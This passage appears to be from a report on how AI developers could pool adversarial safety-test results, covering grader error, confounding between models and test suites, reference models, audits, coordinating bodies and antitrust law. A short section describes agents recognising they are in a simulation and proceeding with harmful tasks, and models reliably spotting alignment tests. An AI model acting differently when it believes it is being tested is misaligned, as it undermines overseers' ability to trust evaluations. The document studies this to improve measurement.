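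If each developer tests its model only with its own scaffold, its results describe the model and scaffold together. That suits a developer that wants to know how its product behaves. It is a problem for developers that want to pool results about a pattern they expect models to share, because the scaffold may cause part of the pattern.

### When two failure rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare rates from adversarial tests. The estimands must be comparable, and each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand, neither of which depends on sample size.

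Developers can measure different quantities without noticing. Suppose two developers each test a model that gives a harmful response 2% of the time to every prompt in a suite. Developer A samples one response per prompt and reports a failure rate of 2%. Developer B samples ten and counts a failure if any of them is harmful, so it reports 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with 100 prompts. The rate for single responses stayed near 20% under most settings, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the responses became more random.

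The prompts may also fail to represent the behaviour the developer wants to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published study had used to test for violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high "failure" rate on the ten prompts showed little about safety.

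Graders add errors of their own. If α is the true failure rate, the observed rate is on average

observed rate = (share of failures caught) × α + (share of safe responses wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Unequal grader errors can create a difference between two models or hide one, as these invented figures show.

| | True failure rate | Failures caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Observed rate |
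|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models: A | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Equal models: B | 10% | 90% | 6% | 14.4% |
| Unequal models: A | 5% | 95% | 6% | 10.5% |
| Unequal models: B | 15% | 65% | 1% | 10.6% |

In the first pair, any homogeneity test would reject pooling given a large enough sample, although the models are equally safe. In the second pair, the developers would have to run hundreds of thousands of prompts before a test was likely to detect any difference, and the measured difference would still be much smaller than the real one. When failures are rare, wrongly flagged safe responses matter most, because safe responses far outnumber unsafe ones.

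Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee the same pattern of errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader flags 76% of the first model's failures and 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model.

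Errors of this size are realistic. In the second joint exercise, the automated grader and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common reason was that the automated grader accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one grader and from 23% to 41% for the other. Both graders were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

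Such errors can distort the language effect that developers might want to pool. If a model fails on 10% of prompts in both English and Swahili, but the grader catches 90% of failures in English and 60% in Swahili, the model will appear safer in Swahili. Another developer with a better grader would find no language effect, and a homogeneity test would reject equality of the two developers' effects because their graders differ.

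### Why model and suite effects are inseparable

Even careful developers face a more basic problem if each tests only its own model with its own suite. Let "suite" cover the prompts, the grader and the settings, and suppose that model and suite effects add up on the log-odds scale. Then:

difference in results = (model A − model B) + (suite A − suite B)

The developers observe only failure rates, which combine the effects of the model and the test suite. If A's failure rate is 5% and B's is 15%, B's model may be worse, or B may have written harder prompts. If both rates are 10%, the models may be alike, or a worse model may have faced an easier suite. A homogeneity test may therefore reject equality because the suites differ, or fail to reject it because differences between the models and between the suites cancel out. Adding prompts makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise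 but doesn't separate the model's effect from the suite's.

A Bayesian prior can produce separate estimates of the two effects, but the separation would come from the prior rather than the data. Hardy and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that share no models or scaffolds. Their own data don't have this problem because nine models appear on every benchmark and shared scaffolds link the benchmarks.

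The problem is less severe for slopes than for overall failure rates. If B's suite is harder by the same amount in log odds for every prompt, a separate intercept for each developer absorbs the difference and leaves the effect of Swahili unchanged. But if A's staff wrote their Swahili prompts from scratch and B translated its prompts by machine, B's language effect includes the effect of translation quality, which a separate intercept doesn't remove.

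### Shared items

Shared items are prompts that every developer runs on its own model. If the developers also use the same grader and settings, a difference in results on these items can't come from different prompts. The Stanford AIMS Lab's results page for HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, shows the complete version of this design. It lists results for all 29 models on all 140 items, with verdicts from two separate graders.

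Developers would probably share far fewer items. With 30 shared items and failure rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference between two models is 7.7 percentage points if their results are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 because the same items tend to be hard for both, the standard error falls to 5.5 points.

The developers' private prompts can't improve this estimate. If each suite may have its own level of difficulty and is run on only one model, the private results provide no information about the difference between the models' baselines. They can still help estimate slopes, as long as features such as language mean the same thing in both suites.

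The shared items also have to represent the behaviour of interest, since one model may do better than another on these 30 prompts and worse on the rest. Developers that see the items could train their models on them, even by accident, and their scores would then overstate how safe the models are. A trusted third party or a secure enclave could hold the items, but the developers would have to replace them from time to time.

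### A reference model

Developers that don't want to exchange prompts can each test the same reference model with their own suite and grader. Suppose they get these failure rates from 100 prompts each:

| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 5% | 15% |
| Reference model | 10% | 27% |

Each developer's model has a little under half the reference model's odds of failure. This suggests that A's and B's models are about equally safe and that B's suite is harder or its grader stricter. In percentage points, the gaps are 5 for A and 12 for B, so the conclusion again depends on the scale.

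The adjustment makes the comparison less precise because it adds the reference model's sampling error. The standard error of the difference in log odds rises from 0.54 to 0.67 if all four results are independent, or to somewhat less than 0.67 if both models tend to fail on the same prompts. At 0.67, the MSE test would reject pooling only if the adjusted odds of failure differed by a factor of about six or more.

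The method assumes that a suite is equally hard for every model, which is doubtful when developers write prompts with their own model's weaknesses in mind. A model may then look worse than the reference model only because its developer knew where to probe. Test settings can also affect models unequally. A limit on response length, like one of the faults in the 2024 pilot, does more harm to a model that writes out long reasoning. If the reference model gives short answers, its results will not reveal the fault.

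The reference model must also fail often enough for developers to tell which suite is harder, which they can't do if it never fails on either. An older open model may fail more often than the developers' own models, which helps, but it is also less likely to respond to prompts the way newer models do.

### Suite features, calibrated graders and common formats

Developers can also include differences between their suites in the regression. Suppose both models fail on 5% of single-message prompts and 15% of long conversations. If 40% of A's prompts are long conversations and 80% of B's are, the overall failure rates are 9% and 13%, even though the models behave identically. Including conversation length as a feature removes the difference. If a feature's effect may differ between suites, each developer can keep its own coefficient for it under Theorem 2.5 of Zhou and colleagues.

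Regression can adjust only for features that the developers record and that vary within a suite. If all of developer A's prompts are single messages and all of developer B's are long conversations, regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of developer.

Calibrating the grader removes another source of difference. People regrade a sample of responses to estimate how often the grader misses failures and how often it flags safe responses. The developer can then correct the observed rate:

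true rate = (observed rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 6% of safe responses, an observed failure rate of 14.4% corrects to (14.4 − 6)/(90 − 6), or 10%. If the developer ran 100 prompts and estimated these error rates from a separate sample of 100 safe responses and 10 failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is 5.0 points, compared with 3.0 for a perfect grader. With so few prompts, having people grade every response would be simpler. Calibration is more useful for large suites, but each developer has to repeat it for each model and language because the grader's errors vary with both. Calibration also can't correct for disagreement between the developers' human graders about what counts as harm.

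A common reporting format makes differences easier to find. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared format and database for benchmark results. According to the article, scores on nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Fewer than a quarter of the results the project collected included settings such as temperature, and only 2% had the name of the platform that served the model. When the team reran some tests from an established leaderboard, most results matched, and it could trace the mismatches to procedural faults.

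The format lets contributors leave fields blank, and prompt-by-prompt results are optional. A blank field at least shows other developers that a setting is unknown. But Chouldechova and colleagues caution that comparability problems often cannot be corrected afterwards without very detailed logs. Developers that exchange only summary statistics should therefore keep their logs in case a test rejects equality.

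The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has moved towards shared practice. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should state what they are measuring before they begin and report enough for others to repeat the test, but had not agreed on what information to share or how flexible report templates should be. A later best-practice document from the network, NAAIMES (2026), has sections on running an evaluation, tracking its results and debugging it.

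### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 beside those for four of its own models. Because both companies' models faced the same tests, a difference between them can't come simply from one company having written harder prompts. This partly crossed design is the closest two developers have come to solving the confounding problem.

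Evaluators can run one model from each developer on both developers' suites to check whether the models differ by the same amount in each. Suppose A's model fails on 12% of A's prompts and 9% of B's, while B's model fails on 8% of A's prompts and 15% of B's. Each model does worse on its own developer's suite, perhaps because that developer knew the model's weaknesses. The gap between the models changes by 10 percentage points from one suite to the other. With 100 prompts per combination and independent results, the standard error of that change is 6.2 points, so even this large reversal would not be statistically significant.

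OpenAI and Anthropic could not make this check for most behaviours because their suites covered different things. OpenAI tested how models handle conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements and scheming. Anthropic tested some related topics, such as cooperation with misuse, as well as whistleblowing and what it called bizarre behaviour. Where the suites overlapped, a result found in both is more credible. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to attempts to bypass safeguards, and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse.

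OpenAI's results also show why a common suite may not test all models equally. For one test, people searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to the other models. Claude might have had different weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI says this prevents a strict like-for-like comparison.

In another test, the automated grader often marked a response as a failure when the model redirected a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing it. The grader made this error for every model, but more often for the two Claude models. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grader errors. A homogeneity test on the published scores would have counted that gap as a difference between models.

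The effect of reasoning also varied. Turning it on didn't always help, and Claude Opus 4 did worse on the scheming tests with reasoning than without it. These results suggest that the effect depends on both the model and the test, so developers may not be able to pool it across models.

In the exercise, OpenAI tested Claude through a public interface, which shows that developers can test one another's models without exchanging weights. The exercise was not designed to support pooling. OpenAI had more experience with its own models, and both companies switched off some external safeguards to let the tests run. An exercise designed for pooling would need test suites that overlap in subject, a grader calibrated separately for each model, and results for every prompt.

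### From test results to failures in use

A failure rate from a test suite applies to that suite's mix of prompts. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a developer can divide prompts into categories, estimate the rate in each, and weight those rates by each category's share of use. For the earlier results, A and B each ran 50 prompts in English and 50 in Swahili.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
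|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 6% | 8% | 2 |
| Swahili prompts | 14% | 24% | 10 |
| Half of use in each language | 10% | 16% | 6 |
| 95% of use in English | 6.4% | 8.8% | 2.4 |

Whether pooling helps can depend on the choice of population. If the observed gaps are the true ones, pooling the overall rates would increase the error when half of use is in each language (a break-even gap of about 4.6 points) but reduce it when 95% of use is in English (about 4.9 points). Developers that pool overall rates must therefore agree on one population of uses and state it. If A's and B's actual users differ, each can apply its own weights to pooled coefficients, provided that those coefficients hold in actual use.

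Weighting can't correct for categories the suite leaves out. It also requires knowing what share of real requests are harmful, which is usually tiny. If a model fails on 10% of harmful prompts and one conversation in 10,000 contains such a prompt, about one conversation in 100,000 leads to a failure. OpenAI warns that its tests are deliberately difficult and do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour.

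Two models with equal coefficients in tests may have different coefficients in use. Suppose developer A's model and developer B's model both fail on 5% of harmful prompts in English and 10% in Swahili. In its product, A adds a filter that stops 80% of harmful responses in either language, which leaves failure rates of 1% and 2%. B's filter stops 80% in English but only 20% in Swahili, which leaves 1% and 8%. The failure rate in Swahili is then twice the English rate in A's product and eight times the English rate in B's. Developers that tested the models without filters would not detect this difference.

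Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation, and some went ahead with a harmful task while warning against doing it in reality. In English, there were at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. UK AISI found that better test software made simulated tasks hard to tell from real use, but that models could still reliably pick out alignment tests when asked to. If one model recognises tests more often than another, the two could get the same test results but behave differently in real use.

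Tests built from real conversations could narrow this gap. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced some simulated environments with records of past conversations and has the model generate the next turn. Even noisy public collections predicted behaviour well. Developers could use such records to compare a coefficient in tests with the same coefficient in conditions closer to real use, though each company's records reflect its own users.

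The most direct check is to grade a sample of conversations after release, but this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to a failure, a million conversations contain about ten failures. A grader that wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe conversations would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, and people would have to read every flagged conversation to find the ten failures.

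## A procedure for three developers, and who would run it

Suppose developers A, B and C want to know how much their models' safeguards weaken under multi-turn pressure, where a user keeps arguing for several more messages after a refusal. None of them has enough prompts to measure the effect well, so they consider combining their results. All the test results in this example are invented.

They could work through eight steps.

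1. Agree on the estimand and on the difference that matters. The estimand here is the change in the log odds of failure when a harmful request comes with pressure instead of in a single message. The developers decide that a gap of 0.7 between two models would matter, because pressure would then multiply one model's odds of failure by twice as much as the other's.
2. Choose the shared items and the reference model, and write down the analysis. The plan lists the features in the regression, the number of prompts and runs, the tests, and what the developers will do after each possible result.
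3. Run the tests and fit the regressions locally. Each developer also runs its own suite on the reference model.
4. Exchange summary statistics.
5. Compare the results for the reference model. If they disagree, stop and look for the cause.
6. Test whether the effects for the developers' own models are close enough to pool.
7. Pool fully, pool partially or keep the results separate, as the plan requires.
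8. Report the separate, partially pooled and fully pooled estimates, including those the developers decided not to use.

### What the developers can work out in advance

The developers expect standard errors of about 0.35. The standard error of the difference between two models, which is also the break-even gap, would then be about 0.5. The MSE test would reject pooling two models only if their estimates were at least 1.3 apart. Two one-sided tests could never show that a gap is below 0.7, because that margin is less than 1.645 times the standard error of the difference.

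The developers therefore know before they start that a passed test will be weak evidence that their models are alike. They need some other reason to expect similar effects, such as similar safety training. Their plan allows full pooling only if all three predicted gaps are below 0.5, the reference model reveals no problem, and the MSE test doesn't reject. Otherwise they will use partial pooling to study the effect of pressure, and each developer will rely on its own results when deciding whether to release a model.

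### Checking the reference model

The developers exchange these results. Each standard error applies to both estimates in its row.

| | Effect on own model | Effect on reference model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| C | 2.40 | 1.30 | 0.40 |

If each developer's model fails on 10% of single-message requests, these effects mean that under pressure A's model fails on 20% of requests, B's on 25% and C's on 55%. To get standard errors of this size, A would need about 390 prompts, B about 270 and C about 190, half of them with pressure.

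For the reference model, Cochran's Q is 0.65, far below the critical value of 6.0, so there is no evidence that the three suites measure the effect differently. If C had found an effect of 2.50 on the reference model, Q would be 11.5. C's suite or grader would then be the likely cause of its high estimate, and the developers should fix the problem before they compare their own models.

The check is reassuring but not conclusive. Subtracting each developer's reference result from its own model's result gives −0.10, 0.10 and 1.10. C still stands out, but the subtraction adds the reference model's sampling error. Q for these differences is only 3.0 if all the errors are independent. If the two models' errors on each suite have a correlation of 0.5, Q is 6.1, just above the critical value. Each developer can estimate this correlation from its own logs.

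The developers can use the shared items to check the graders more directly. The reference model's responses to these items contain nothing confidential, so they can exchange them and have all three graders mark the same responses. If C's grader flags many responses that the others pass, C's figures need correcting.

### Testing and pooling

To compute Q for the developers' own models, the coordinator gives each estimate y a weight w of one over its squared standard error. The weights are 11.1, 8.2 and 6.3.

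Q = Σwy² − (Σwy)²/Σw = 52.989 − 32.868²/25.524 = 10.7

The formula uses only totals, which secure aggregation could supply. With 2 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 6.0 for equality and about 8.6 for the MSE test, so both tests reject (p = 0.005 and p = 0.02). Under the plan, the developers may not pool fully.

Full pooling would give all three models an effect of 1.29, with a standard error of 0.20. This would move C's estimate by nearly three of its own standard errors. If the separate estimates were exactly right, pooling would make the estimates for A and C less accurate, but it would improve the estimate for B, whose effect happens to be near the average.

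DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives a between-developer variance of 0.52, or a standard deviation of 0.72. Partial pooling then moves each developer's estimate 15% to 23% of the way towards the common mean of 1.40.

| | Separate | Partially pooled | Fully pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| C | 2.40 | 2.17 | 1.29 |
| C's failure rate under pressure | 55% | 49% | 29% |

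With only three estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the between-developer standard deviation runs from about 0.2 to 5.3. Using the half-normal prior that Friede and colleagues recommend, at a scale of 0.5, would lower C's estimate from 2.17 to about 2.0. The plan should therefore name the method as well as the decision to use partial pooling.

### The temptation to pool A and B

A and B differ by 0.30, less than the standard error of the difference, 0.46. Pooling them without C gives an effect of 0.93 with a standard error of 0.23, which looks like a good result for both. But the developers did not plan to pool this pair, and would be choosing it because the two estimates turned out to be close.

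Among three developers, at least one pair will nearly always have similar estimates. Suppose the true effects vary across developers with a standard deviation twice the standard error of each estimate, roughly as they seem to here. Two developers chosen in advance would pass the Chow test 62% of the time, but at least one of the three possible pairs would pass 96% of the time.

The choice of pair can also be ambiguous. B and C differ by 2.4 standard errors, so the MSE test would also allow pooling them, although it rejects pooling A with C. B's effect would be 0.93 if pooled with A and 1.66 if pooled with C, so B would have a reason to prefer A.

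Averaging only the two closest estimates reduces accuracy even when all three true effects are equal. With equal standard errors, the typical error of that average is 38% larger than the typical error of an average of all three. It is also 13% larger than the usual formula gives, because the formula doesn't account for the developers choosing which estimate to leave out by its value.

Pooling A and B would be easier to defend if the plan had named them as a group, for example because C had not trained its model on long conversations. If the idea of grouping them comes only from the results, A and B can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts.

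### What a developer could gain

C's result is embarrassing, and averaging would hide much of it. The next table shows how C's partially pooled estimate changes if C reports dishonestly while A and B report honestly, or if C runs a smaller test.

| What C does | Effect reported | Standard error | Q | C's partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 2.40 | 0.40 | 10.7 | 2.17 |
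| Reports the lowest of five independent runs | 1.93 on average | 0.40 | 5.2 | 1.61 |
| Uses a quarter as many prompts | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 1.36 |
| Reports a false figure | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

In every row except the first, both homogeneity tests would allow full pooling. The smaller test is the most awkward case because the developer says nothing false. Partial pooling moves an imprecise estimate further towards the mean, so a developer with a bad model gains by testing it less. Requiring a minimum number of prompts removes most of this advantage, as does basing release decisions on each model's separate result.

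Other participants have milder versions of the same incentive. A developer with a good model may refuse to take part because pooling would make its model look worse. If only developers with poor results to hide are eager to pool, the common mean will not represent the industry.

### What outsiders can check

Before testing, each developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its prompts, grader instructions and analysis code, which makes it harder to change the test after seeing the results. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the files, and in practice it doesn't reveal their contents. An auditor who later receives the files can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. The hash doesn't show whether the developer had already tried several test suites and committed to the one with the most flattering results.

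Audits can catch false grades with little work. To lower its estimate from 2.40 to 1.40, C would have to relabel about 23 of the 52 failures among its 95 multi-turn trials. An auditor who regraded 10 of the 95 trials at random would find at least one false grade about 95% of the time. Regrading would not reveal that C had run the suite five times and kept one run. To detect that, the auditor needs a complete record of runs, preferably from a system that the testing team can't edit.

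If the reference model is publicly available, the coordinator can repeat the tests on it, at least for the shared items. A mismatch would expose an error or a false report. But a developer could report honestly on the reference model and still misstate the results for its own model.

Evaluators placed inside a company can check more than auditors who arrive after testing. They can watch the tests run, compare the number of runs with computing records, and confirm that the tested model is the one the company plans to release. They may also learn about results missing from the official report. Their value depends on how much the company lets them see and whether they can publish without its approval. They cannot make a badly designed test suite informative. If each evaluator works inside only one company, someone still has to compare their findings across companies.

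### Who could coordinate

The coordinator has a fairly small job. It holds the shared items, records the commitments, collects a dozen numbers and publishes the analysis. It needs the developers' trust more than legal powers, although without such powers it can't force a reluctant developer to take part.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one body that could run the procedure, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents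 and certifying outside auditors. As of late September, nobody had explained what powers it would have to enforce those standards.

The procedure needs common testing standards and qualified auditors, but the standards body would belong to the companies whose results it compared. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. If only the three founders wrote the plan, they could favor their own models when choosing the shared test items and deciding how large a difference matters.

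The Frontier Model Forum, an older industry group, already shares safety information among its members. Lawfare points out that it has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, its members include the planned body's three founders, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not SpaceXAI or any startup.

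Government AI safety institutes have the most relevant experience. Their joint exercises showed that separate testers can agree on a protocol, share logs and trace a disagreement to its cause. The institutes also don't sell competing models. But they depend on governments whose priorities may change, and developers may hesitate to give a state body figures that could later support action against them.

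Independent evaluators could start soonest because a small exercise needs no new institution, but they usually need the developers' cooperation to get access. For a trial with three companies, an independent evaluator or a government institute seems the best choice, with the industry body setting a common reporting format if it launches.

### Competition law

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and how it applies to safety testing in the US is uncertain. Just Security considers some sharing of information about AI security risks presumably lawful, but reports that company lawyers are reluctant to approve it. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they are working on new ones. The agencies often take months to give an opinion on a particular plan, and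 a favourable opinion doesn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

The public dispute is mostly about agreements to slow AI development, which raise a more serious problem than exchanging test results does. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that subscribers sued the four companies in September over an alleged agreement of this kind. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

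Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another top US official was more open, saying enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before they judge them.

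Antitrust specialists see room for cooperation without a new exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of experts mostly opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standards organisation could address safety within existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than people might assume from the debate.

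The procedure is easier to defend if the developers keep the statistics separate from decisions about release. Just Security warns that joint limits on releasing models could resemble an agreement to restrict output, which courts may treat as illegal without weighing its benefits. An agreement to hold back any model above a certain failure rate might come close to this. The developers can avoid the problem by publishing their estimates and letting each company set its own limit. They should also exclude prices, costs and release dates from the exchange.

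The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would give some exchanges firmer protection by exempting companies that share information in good faith to evaluate or test for listed risks. These risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, and loss of the ability to monitor or shut down an AI system. The companies would have to limit other uses of what they receive and prove that they acted only for this purpose.

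If A, B and C measure how pressure affects responses to requests about biological weapons, their exchange would probably qualify for the exemption. A suite that also included requests about fraud and self-harm would be harder to defend, because those don't obviously fall under any listed risk. A developer that used the results to advertise its model as safer than C's could also lose the exemption.

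### One tester for every model

The main alternative is for one organisation to run the same tests on every model. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, has such a leaderboard, and NIST has a 2026 programme that uses hidden data. Using the same prompts, grader and settings for every model removes differences between testers. If the prompts stay hidden, developers can't train on them or choose the ones on which their models do well.

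A central tester could also solve the sample-size problem without assuming that the models are alike. If A, B and C gave it their suites, it could run all 850 prompts on each model. The standard error for C's model would fall from 0.40 to about 0.19, slightly less than the 0.20 from full pooling. The estimate would describe C's model alone, averaged over the three suites. Because every model would face the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty could not explain any remaining gap between them.

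This requires access that developers may not grant. The tester needs to query every model, ideally before release, and the developers have to trust it with their prompts. The tester also needs substantial computing power. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a US organisation test the most powerful models before release and that industry provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not decided whether their planned body would run tests itself, a job that now belongs to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

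Central testing also means that one tester's mistakes can affect the results for every model. If the tester's grader misses failures in Swahili, it will probably miss them for all the models, and no second tester will produce a conflicting result. Several organisations with different test suites are more likely to expose such faults, if they test at least some of the same models.

Even with a common test, C's model might respond to pressure much more strongly than the others, and pooling its effect with theirs would still be misleading. But with 850 prompts for each model, the developers would have less reason to pool.
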